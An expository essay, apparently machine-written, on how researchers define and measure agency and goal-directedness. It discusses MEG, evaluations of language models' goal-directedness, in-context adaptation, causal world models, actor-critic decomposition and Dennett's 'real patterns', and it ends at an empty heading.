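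$$Q_\beta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[u+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\right].$$

The expectation is over the next state, $s'$. At the last step there are no later consequences, so only $u$ remains.

To find the best $\beta$, a computer compares the utility the real system and the model agent achieve. It raises $\beta$ if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse. This always leads towards the best value, because prediction accuracy has a single peak as $\beta$ varies. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At $\beta=0$ the model mouse gets the cheese only half the time, so the computer raises $\beta$ until it reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, where the model mouse also succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

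Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. The multiplier can be negative, so consistent failure scores as highly as consistent success. The score lies between zero and the number of decisions multiplied by $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. It measures the evidence for a goal over pure chance, so larger problems allow higher scores. A system that makes the uniquely best choice in each of 20 two-way decisions scores 13.9, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one against chance.

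MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top edge, and at each step wind has a 30 per cent chance of blowing the agent one square towards it. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 at the cliff and loses 1 on every other square. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy at each size. They first used the true reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy.

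| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. But the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it much better. The same policy therefore scores 18.9 or 35.4 depending on which goals the observer considers. (In the first row the search found nothing as good as the true reward. A search with a neural network guarantees only a lower bound.)

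In another experiment, the agent took a random action with a fixed probability. An error rate of 10 per cent reduced the score for the true reward from 37.8 to 2.4, a surprisingly large drop. This is probably because the model agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the tested agent was as likely to step towards the cliff as away from it. Orseau and colleagues' epsilon-greedy agents would make this kind of mistake, so the two methods can disagree sharply about a system that makes random errors.

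MEG avoids the first objection, because a mouse with a single two-way decision can get the maximum score of log 2, or about 0.69. But comparing the goal only with chance makes the second objection harder to answer, because the rock's score depends on which outputs the observer lists. If the observer lists both moving and staying put, the rock's staying put also scores 0.69 for the goal of stopping the water. If the observer lists only staying put, the maximum is log 1, which is zero.

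MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations in which they measure it. They suggest that measuring it under interventions might solve the problem, but leave this to later work. A small calculation supports this suggestion. Suppose the pipe is narrow half the time, and that when it is wide the rock can stop the water only by moving so that a bigger stone rolls into its place. A rock that always stays now stops the water half the time, no more often than random behaviour would, so the best $\beta$ and the score are both zero. A mouse that follows the cheese from side to side still scores 0.69.

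MacDermott and colleagues also show that if a decision affects a goal only through an intermediate variable, the system's MEG score is at least as high for that variable as for the goal. The mouse on the ice affects whether it gets the cheese only through the square where it ends up, so MEG can never show that it cares more about the cheese than about the square. Kenton and colleagues can show this by intervening to cut the link between the square and the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their result also saves an observer from looking far ahead, because a system that pursues something next week through what it does tomorrow will already look goal-directed tomorrow.

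MEG also cannot be calculated from a recording of the system alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment and seeing what they achieve.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test MEG on some unusual cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and an observer can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any behaviour counts as optimal. But MEG gives zero in the first case, as they concede in a footnote, and also in the second if every move has the same utility. A zero means only that these circumstances provide no evidence of a goal. The mouse may still want cheese, which an observer could find out by putting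 some in the maze.

Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate these goals by swapping the cheese for another piece or for bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. They also ask how a measure can distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but can't achieve it. This question matters most for language models, which fail at many tasks they appear to be attempting.

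### Measurements on language models

A language model's score for goal-directedness would be meaningless if any goal were allowed. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own outputs, so measuring a model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes isn't informative. The researchers who have measured language models chose a task with a definite goal and gave it to the model.

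Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goals from ability by asking how much of its ability a model uses. If $R_\pi$ is the result the model achieves, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the best result possible with the model's abilities, they define

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}.$$

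In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10 per cent. To find $R_c$, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose a random tower averages 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 16.8 cm, and the model reaches 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

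They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take several measurements. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

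The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on small tasks than on large ones, which behaviour alone can't fully confirm. A model that underused its abilities equally on both would get a perfect score, because the method would count the shortfall as lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption. If it were false, they would expect either full scores everywhere or a decline that the length of the text could explain, and they found neither. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so one that takes few measurements could be pursuing that goal instead.

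Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that an approach like this might deal with a stone that supposedly craves cheese, since the stone's abilities are so limited. But taken literally, the formula counts the rock in the pipe as fully goal-directed. The best the rock can do with its abilities is stay put, and it does, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the rock scores 1. The measure is useful for assessing how hard an agent is trying, but somebody has to decide first that the system is an agent.

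Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that researchers need to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. A model might fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly, and a model with the wrong goal might behave well because doing so is useful to it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on mazes given as text. It made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

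In the most revealing behavioural test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Observing the model only in mazes with locked doors would not have revealed that it goes for useless keys, because fetching the key is correct there. The researchers discovered this from behaviour by changing whether the key was useful, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend.

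Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. It identified about 70 to 75 per cent of the cells correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been optimal in the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from the model representing the maze inaccurately rather than from its lacking a goal.

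This evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards any given square, so a wrong move will often fit a wrong map by chance. In the mazes with the most walls, where chance matches are less likely, the figure falls to 37 per cent. The real maze also predicts the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map does (about 87 per cent against 82.5). The researchers raised the map's figure by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

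Examining a system's internals could, in principle, answer the question that a record of its behaviour leaves open. Someone who knows that the thing in the pipe is solid stone can predict, without widening the pipe, that it won't respond. A comparable prediction about a neural network requires knowing which internal states cause its actions. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the starting position had moved. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, at the points where it reads the grid or is about to move. Changing a single layer at the places where they had decoded the map had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model uses those activations to find its way, even though the map can be decoded from them.

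## What counts as the system: boundaries, parts and the process that made it

A thermostat is one system, and the thermostat together with the engineers who designed it is another. A definition can consistently count one as an agent and not the other. Two definitions that seem to disagree about "the thermostat" may therefore each be right about a different system.

### The finished system and the process that made it

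Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the installed thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it is not an agent by their definition. But designers who knew about the cooler would probably have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its *creation process* (the design, training or evolution that produced a system) is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and generally no longer responds when its actions start to have different effects.

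What experimenters find depends on when they make the change and who is in a position to respond:

| When the cooler arrives | Response | What adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the design stage, with the designers' knowledge | The designers make a different thermostat | The thermostat with its designers |
| After installation, with nobody at home | None | Nothing |
| After installation, with the householder at home | The householder has it rewired | The thermostat with the householder |

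The best argument for including the creation process is that it separates design from luck. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as AlphaGo's network, the two networks would play identically. Orseau and colleagues use only behaviour, so their calculation would give the same answer for both. But if Go had had different rules, training would have produced a network that played well under those rules, while the generator would have produced the same weights. The generated network therefore suits its goal only by luck, as the rock suits the pipe.

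Orseau and colleagues can reply that someone playing against the network has to predict its next move, and the network's history makes no difference to that task. "It wants to win" is as useful a description of the lucky network as of the trained one.

The creation process can also be a poor guide to what the finished system does. Suppose engineers train a program in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner, then stop training and move the cheese. The program still goes to the corner. If the engineers had moved the cheese before training, training would have produced a different policy, so by Kenton and colleagues' test the goal of the training process is cheese. But the goal of reaching the corner fits the finished program's behaviour much better, and anyone who uses the program needs to know that.

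Including the creation process also makes it easy for a system to count as an agent. A carpenter who learned that people's legs had become shorter would make lower chairs, so a chair together with its carpenter counts as an agent, although the carpenter does all the adapting. Kenton and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They don't say how to measure how much of that goal-directedness belongs to the finished system.

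In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Experimenters could change a mechanism, wait for an hour, a year or a million years, and record what had adapted. The installed thermostat by itself would never be recorded as having adapted.

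### Frozen systems that adapt within a single run

A system can follow one fixed policy and still behave differently after different experiences. Consider a machine that pulls one of two levers, repeats its choice after a win and changes levers after a loss. Its rule never changes, and it has to remember only its last pull. Suppose the left lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent. The machine then leaves the left lever after one pull in five and the right lever after four in five. If $f$ is the long-run share of pulls on the left, departures in the two directions must balance:

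$$0.2f = 0.8(1-f), \qquad\text{so } f = 0.8.$$

If somebody swaps the levers, the machine soon pulls the right-hand one 80 per cent of the time. When both levers are equally likely to give a reward, so that its choice has no effect, it uses each half the time, whether that likelihood is 90 or 10 per cent. It therefore passes both of Kenton and colleagues' tests for a terminal edge, although nobody has retrained or redesigned it. The thermostat fails because its rule does not depend on what its earlier commands achieved, not because the rule is fixed.

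Many frozen neural networks are more like the lever machine than the thermostat. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes their situation as a loop. At each step the network reads the transcript so far and chooses an action, the environment responds, and the transcript grows to include both. The network's weights stay fixed, so any learning has to come from the growing transcript. The task, which determines how the environment responds, also stays the same for the whole run. It is therefore a natural mechanism for experimenters to change, to see whether the network acts differently towards the end of a run.

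Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a network with frozen weights can carry out a learning method. They study transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to estimate how much reward a policy will earn. Some weight settings that minimise the training error make the network carry out *temporal difference learning* on whatever data it receives. This standard method corrects each estimate using the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. The proof doesn't show that training always finds such settings. *Vintix II* (2026) demonstrates this general kind of adaptation in continuous control, on tasks outside its training.

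In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Kenton and colleagues' test. They gave seven language models tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. They then changed something that a successful solution had relied on, without changing the goal or telling the model. For example, the folder where the solution saved its results might become read-only. They kept a changed task only if the original reference solution now failed, an adapted one worked, and the model they used for checking never succeeded without adapting.

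On the first of three sets of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97 per cent of the originals and 74.5 per cent of the changed versions. The average for all seven models fell from 84 to 53 per cent. The models often came across evidence of the change without working out its cause, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and give up early. Despite these large drops, the remaining successes are good evidence that frozen models can adapt within a run. The models recovered a substantial part of the lost performance when Singh and colleagues told them what had changed. Kenton and colleagues ask only whether a system would adapt if it knew about a change, so the tasks with no warning are a harder test than their definition requires.

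*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests whether a frozen network uses the connection between actions and their effects. The network predicts what actions will do in simulated visual worlds. On unfamiliar combinations of rules, its accuracy was 31.6 per cent with no context and 69.3 per cent with the largest context. When the researchers reassigned the actions in the context so that they no longer matched the outcomes, accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent, and the model reached goals no more often than with no context. Under one unfamiliar rule, the model often predicted movement through a gate that should have blocked it.

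Sometimes the system that adapts is larger than the network. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 9 billion parameters series of related tasks, such as fixing faults in a single code repository. With no record of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. With transcripts of its earlier attempts in its input and its weights still frozen, it succeeded 49.4 per cent of the time. Updating the weights as well raised this only to 51.6 per cent, so about nine tenths of the largest improvement came without changing any weights. A separate program stored the transcripts and selected which ones to show the model, which would otherwise have started every task afresh. When the weights are frozen, an observer therefore finds a system that learns only if the boundary includes the stored transcripts.

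### What a robustly adapting system must contain

The lever machine adapts to only one kind of change, and not very well, since it still pulls the worse lever a fifth of the time. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if a system copes well with a very wide range of changes without retraining, its policy must contain as much information as a causal model of everything that influences its utility.

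A small example shows why. Suppose a system bets on whether it will rain, without seeing the weather, and earns 1 if it is right. Experimenters can cause or prevent rain, and they tell the system their plans. They announce that they will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the chance is now $q+(1-q)p$, and the system should switch its bet from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If a system that always bets optimally switches at $q = 3/8$, then

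$$\tfrac38+\tfrac58\,p=\tfrac12, \qquad\text{so } p=0.2.$$

Next, the experimenters make the sky cloudy and announce that they will prevent rain with probability $q$. If the system now switches from "rain" to "dry" at 3/8, then $\tfrac58 P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{cloudy}))=\tfrac12$, so the chance of rain when they make the sky cloudy is 0.8. The bets show that clouds cause rain. Forcing a barometer to read "low" shouldn't move the switching point, because barometers don't cause rain. A system that had learned only that low readings go with rain would switch too early in the first experiment and lose money.

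In the general proof, Richens and Everitt also mix interventions in varying proportions and look for the points where the best decision changes. From those points, they can work out every causal link among the variables that influence the utility, including variables the system never observes. The method fails only for finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

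The system doesn't have to be perfect. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the chance of rain is $P$, the wrong bet has a regret of $|2P-1|$. A system whose regret never exceeds 0.1 must therefore switch while $P$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, so a switch at $q=3/8$ shows only that the natural chance of rain is between 0.12 and 0.28. Richens and Everitt prove that in general, when regret is small, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to it.

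The theorem applies only to systems that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is a strong requirement. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets and diagnoses, so it does not apply to a thermostat or to the mouse on the ice. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for systems that act on their environment and can achieve many goals. That proof assumes the system sees the whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, although the model one can recover from a randomising system is less accurate.

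These results weaken the case for crediting the creation process alone. A thermostat's designers know how heaters work, but the thermostat itself contains none of that knowledge. If a frozen system copes with many changes by itself, it must contain the causal information, however it got there, and it would keep adapting if its makers disappeared. But the theorem doesn't show that the system plans or stores anything like a map, since an enormous table listing the right policy for every possible change would contain the same information.

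### Two ways to merge several agents into one

When Zarncke simulated several identical solar panels, his program reported a single agent. The panels stood apart and did not affect one another, but they all responded identically to the same sunlight, so their records were identical. The program therefore grouped them together, and the group passed the blanket test. Occasionally shading one panel would make its record differ and could lead the program to count it separately.

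Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which their own method merges a human and a robot into one agent. Only the human knows the human's preferences, but the robot sees what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect a utility they share. Algorithm 2 assigns decisions to the same agent whenever terminal edges connect them, and here every decision connects to the same utility, so the two are merged even though their behaviour may have little in common. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, which arises because two agents with one utility violate the first assumption of Theorem 1.

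The panels are merged because they share a cause, and the human and robot because they share a goal. In Kenton and colleagues' graph, giving the robot its own utility would separate it from the human, but shading its camera would not. Their method would probably find no agents among the installed panels if each panel follows a fixed rule that ignores the results of its own movements.

The rule that merges the human and the robot is hard to give up, because the method also uses it to identify one agent acting at different times. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a program makes two decisions in a row, and a human may override either. Both decisions serve the same utility, so the method correctly assigns them to one agent.

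Kenton and colleagues suggest looking instead for loops, in which decision rules depend on one another in a circle. An agent that remembers what it knew and did earlier has no such loop, because it can settle its last decision first and work backwards. The human's and the robot's rules may form one. If the human points at a cup to ask for tea, the best way to point depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the human points. A loop would then indicate two agents. But a person with a failing memory who leaves coded notes for the next day may also create a loop, since the best code depends on how they will read it tomorrow and the best reading depends on the code, so this test might count that person as two agents.

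### One agent or two in an actor-critic program

*Actor-critic* methods in reinforcement learning divide a program into two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these estimates to choose one. Kenton and colleagues model a single step with six variables. The critic produces a list of estimates $Q$, and the actor chooses an action $A$, which leads to a state $S$ and a reward $R$. The actor aims for a high value of $Y=Q(A)$, the estimate for the action it chose. The critic aims for a high value of $W=-(R-Y)^2$, which is greatest when its estimate matches the reward. Their method identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals.

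Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 3. Once the critic has learned this, its estimates are (1, 3) and the actor takes the second action. If experimenters swap the rewards but hold the estimates fixed, the actor still takes the second action, which now gives a reward of only 1. Neither part has high reward as its goal, because the actor follows the estimates and the critic scores just as well for correctly predicting a reward of 1 as for correctly predicting 3.

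In a coarser model, Kenton and colleagues include only the action, the state and the reward. Experimenters who change the rewards don't hold the critic's estimates fixed, because the estimates aren't among the model's variables. The critic relearns, the actor changes its choice, and the method finds a single agent that acts to get reward. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only in what the experimenters hold fixed.

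Not every description is acceptable, though. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had questioned such diagrams because a plausible one included all six variables but treated only the critic as an agent. It would lead a reader to conclude that the program was not trying to influence the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense. The experiments rule this diagram out because they show that the actor's choice adapts too.

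The coarse description also depends on how the critic learns. Suppose the first action always gives a reward of 1, while the second gives 0 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 3. With accurate estimates, the actor takes the second action, and the critic's squared error is 9 every time. A critic that optimised its score perfectly, as Theorem 1 assumes, could lower its estimate for the second action to 0. The actor would then take the first action, the critic would make no error, and the whole program would get a reward of 1 instead of an average of 3. Ordinary training avoids this because it corrects the estimate for whichever action the actor took and doesn't reward the critic for changing the actor's choice.

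### Disagreements that remain

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can often settle the matter by saying whether they mean the device alone or the device with its designers. Similarly, the number of agents in an actor-critic program depends on which parts the modeller lists. The human and the robot are a harder case, because even people who agreed on exactly what each of them knows and does would still need a rule for when two decisions belong to the same agent.

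The dispute over whether AlphaGo's network is an agent also remains even if everyone judges the frozen network alone, without its training. It can still count as an agent for Orseau and colleagues, because the goal of winning is a far shorter description of it than its weights are, but it still does not for Kenton and colleagues, because it would play the same moves if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

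The lever machine gets the opposite verdicts. It passes Kenton and colleagues' tests, but a mechanical rule predicts it much better than a goal does. In a typical record of 100 pulls, 68 follow a win, 32 follow a loss, and 80 are on the better lever. A device with one entry for wins and another for losses gives the record a probability of 1/(69 × 33), or about 1 in 2,300. An agent that wants to win and knows how the levers pay would always pull the better one. The goal therefore has to treat 20 pulls as errors, and it gives the record a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²². The odds are more than 10¹⁹ to 1 that the machine is a device. (An observer could improve the goal's predictions by supposing that the machine believes the levers change often, but "repeat after a win, switch after a loss" is a shorter description.)

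The two tests are more likely to agree about a language model that finds that a folder is read-only and saves its results elsewhere. Its commands change with the circumstances while its goal stays the same. Kenton and colleagues count this as adaptation, and a goal can describe such behaviour more briefly than a list of rules can.

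## Whether a relative definition makes agency subjective

An observer can describe any system as maximising a reward for doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write such a reward down. If a system in state $s$ takes the action $\pi(s)$, let

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

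For any system, we can choose a reward function that gives it the highest possible reward at every step, whatever it does. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. If a system is an agent whenever some goal fits its behaviour, then everything is an agent and the word is uninformative. This is the *triviality objection*, and Dennett's lectern was an early example. The objection seems to threaten relative definitions in particular, because they let the observer choose the description.

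### How the definitions respond

Orseau and colleagues penalize complicated goals, so for AlphaGo's network $R_\pi$ starts with a far lower weight than "win at Go". The penalty has little effect for the rock, because its policy is so short that $R_\pi$ is short too. For the rock, only the comparison with mechanical rules can count against the goal.

Kenton and colleagues require an agent to adapt its behaviour. To show that a broken thermostat has the goal of producing its one output, someone would have to change which output earns the reward and see whether the thermostat's output changes in response. Nobody can do this with $R_\pi$, because it exists only in the observer's description and has no physical mechanism to alter. This is the firmest of the answers, though the result still depends on the modeller's list of variables, as it did for the thermometer.

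Zarncke requires a candidate agent to have a boundary, which excludes arbitrary groupings such as the left half of a cat and the lamp next to it. Contrived goals are a different kind of triviality, and the boundary does not rule them out for a cluster that has passed the test.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor accept that even a doorstop has an interpretation as an agent, but Dennett gives a reason to expect fewer workable interpretations as systems become more complicated. A simple thermostat's states could be about the water in a tank or the speed of a train as easily as about room temperature, because someone could connect it to either. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit hardly any task except heating a room. Dennett thinks that such additions eventually leave only one practical interpretation,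 although others always remain possible in principle.

Abel and colleagues call for principles for choosing frames in response. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity, the obvious candidate, can favour the wrong description. They split a policy $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all the system's rationality and biases. Three degenerate pairs fit any policy: a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero; a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, with $R_\pi$; and a planner that chooses the action with the smallest, with $-R_\pi$.

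A short program can turn any correct pair into one of these by computing $\pi$ and then building the new pair from it. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest correct pair. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify their biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no complexity. Describing a good chess player as someone who wants to lose and always chooses moves that work against that goal is about as simple as describing them as someone who wants to win and plays well.

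The first degenerate pair is a device described in the notation of an agent. Orseau and colleagues exclude it by fixing the planner in advance, so that their agents choose the best output except when they make a random error. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that they cannot be inferred from any amount of observation.

### Why a universal prior does not settle the question

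An observer might try to avoid such choices by using Solomonoff's prior, which, as Orseau and colleagues note, already includes a general planner among the devices. They don't work out the consequences, but the derivation is short.

Suppose that some program can calculate the agent mixture $M_g$, as anyone who wants to use the definition will need. That program takes a history and returns a probability for each output, so it is itself a device. If it is $c$ bits long, the device mixture contains it with a weight of $2^{-c}$, and therefore

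$$M_d \ge 2^{-c}M_g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2\frac{M_g}{M_d}\le c.$$

However long the observer watches, the odds favoring an agent over a device never exceed $2^c$ to 1. Most of those $c$ bits describe a planner and a model of the surroundings. The observer counts these bits in the description of every device but not in that of any agent, and this difference limits the agent's advantage.

There is a limit in the other direction too. Take a system that follows a deterministic rule $d$ of $\ell_d$ bits, and give it a reward of 1 whenever its output is the one $d$ prescribes. Stating this goal takes $\ell_d+k$ bits, where $k$ is the length of the instruction "reward agreement with the following rule". The prescribed output is always the only best one, because departing from it loses a point now and gains nothing later. All $T$ outputs are therefore best for this goal, and Orseau and colleagues'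 closed form gives the record a probability of $1/(T+1)$. Since $M_d$ is never more than 1,

$$\log_2\frac{M_g}{M_d}\;\ge\;-(\ell_d+k)-\log_2(T+1).$$

The last term comes from the unknown error rate and grows very slowly, reaching only 20 bits after a million steps. No goal can give a record a higher probability than $1/(T+1)$, whereas $M_d$ never falls below $2^{-\ell_d}$. The odds for an agent are therefore at most $2^{\ell_d}/(T+1)$, so any system that follows a deterministic rule will eventually count as a device, however purposeful it looks. If the rule is 100 bits long, this bound alone doesn't force that conclusion until about $10^{30}$ steps. An observer can remove the effect by giving half of each goal's weight to agents that never make mistakes, which lowers the odds for an agent by at most a factor of two, or one bit.

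With that repair, the log odds stay between two constants forever. The sceptic who watched the wheeled robot could become almost certain that it was trying to reach the lamp, because the rival hypothesis, that it turned at random, made different predictions. Here, every successful agent has a copy among the devices that makes the same predictions, so more data can't distinguish the two.

The constants depend on the programming language. In a language without commands for planning, $c$ might be 300 bits, and a system that pursues a simple goal in complicated ways could reach odds of nearly $10^{90}$ to 1. In a language that has the agent mixture built in, $c$ might be 5 bits. The odds could then never exceed 32 to 1, and no observer would be more than 97 per cent sure that anything was an agent.

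For prediction, the choice of language hardly matters. *Invariance theorems* guarantee that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, which becomes negligible over a long record. Orseau and colleagues are right that an observer's initial bias about which device they are watching soon fades. But when the question is whether to call the system an agent or a device, the data provide nothing to outweigh the constant that the choice of language introduces.

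Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a similar problem with a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages a system's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. They show that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of universal machine, which acts as the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ways to pick out a natural machine. One could require that it and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but somebody would still have to choose the reference machine.

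### Limits on the observer

Considering every program doesn't settle the matter, so the observer has to leave some out. In the maze experiments, no device could contain a planner, and no agent could have the goal of doing whatever it did. Both are sensible, but the odds of 98,000 to 1 for an agent on the slow route depend on these restrictions.

A limit on computing time is less arbitrary, because planning really is hard. Suppose each doubling of a device's running time adds one bit to its penalty. A device that plans 20 moves ahead by checking every sequence of four possible moves has to check $4^{20}$ sequences, or about a trillion, which adds 40 bits. But in a maze with 40 squares, it could work backwards from the goal, calculating the value of each move from each square 20 times. That takes about 3,200 calculations and adds fewer than 12 bits. An agent can therefore gain much more from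 this penalty where there is no shortcut to planning.

Whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a real observer can include only the methods they know about. If they learned a faster way to plan, they might change their mind about whether a system is an agent, even though the system hadn't changed. Nozick's Martians are the extreme case, since no calculation is too slow for them and a planner is just another program.

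Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that a Martian who doesn't see this has missed something that is really there. An observer is free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

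### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) develops this reply in *Real Patterns*, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few mistakes, sending "five bars" and a list of the mistakes takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

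The saving shrinks as the noise grows. Listing the wrong dots takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent are wrong, about 730 if a quarter are wrong, and all 900 if half are wrong, at which point the pattern is gone.

A critic could invent a language in which one particular picture has a very short name. Dennett replies that the language must be able to describe every picture, and that naming all of them takes 900 bits each. If a receiver can tell where each description in a language ends, then at most one picture in $2^m$ has a description that saves $m$ bits or more. So if somebody fixes the language before seeing the picture and then saves 500 bits, the choice of language is not a believable explanation of the saving.

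Dennett gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about $10^{13}$ of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the computer's next move. An observer who treated the computer as a chess player could often guess the move in their head, with some risk of error.

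This reply refutes the view that agency depends only on the observer. People who bet on their neighbours' beliefs and desires do better than chance, while Dennett notes that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. But improving on the dot-by-dot description is a low standard. "The rock stays where it is" improves on a list of the rock's positions, and "the rock wants to stay where it is" does so nearly as well. Both describe the same real pattern. The pattern shows agency only if describing it with a goal works better than describing it with a mechanical rule, and that comparison again depends on which rules the observer considers and how hard they are to use.

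Dennett also accepts that two different patterns can be equally real. Jones uses a simple description with many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both may profit from betting on their predictions, because Jones can make more bets in the time Brown needs to calculate one. They might interpret a woman called Ella differently, so that Brown predicts she will kill herself and Jones predicts she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he expected, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice of pattern is then up to the observer.

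### Agreement across reasonable frames

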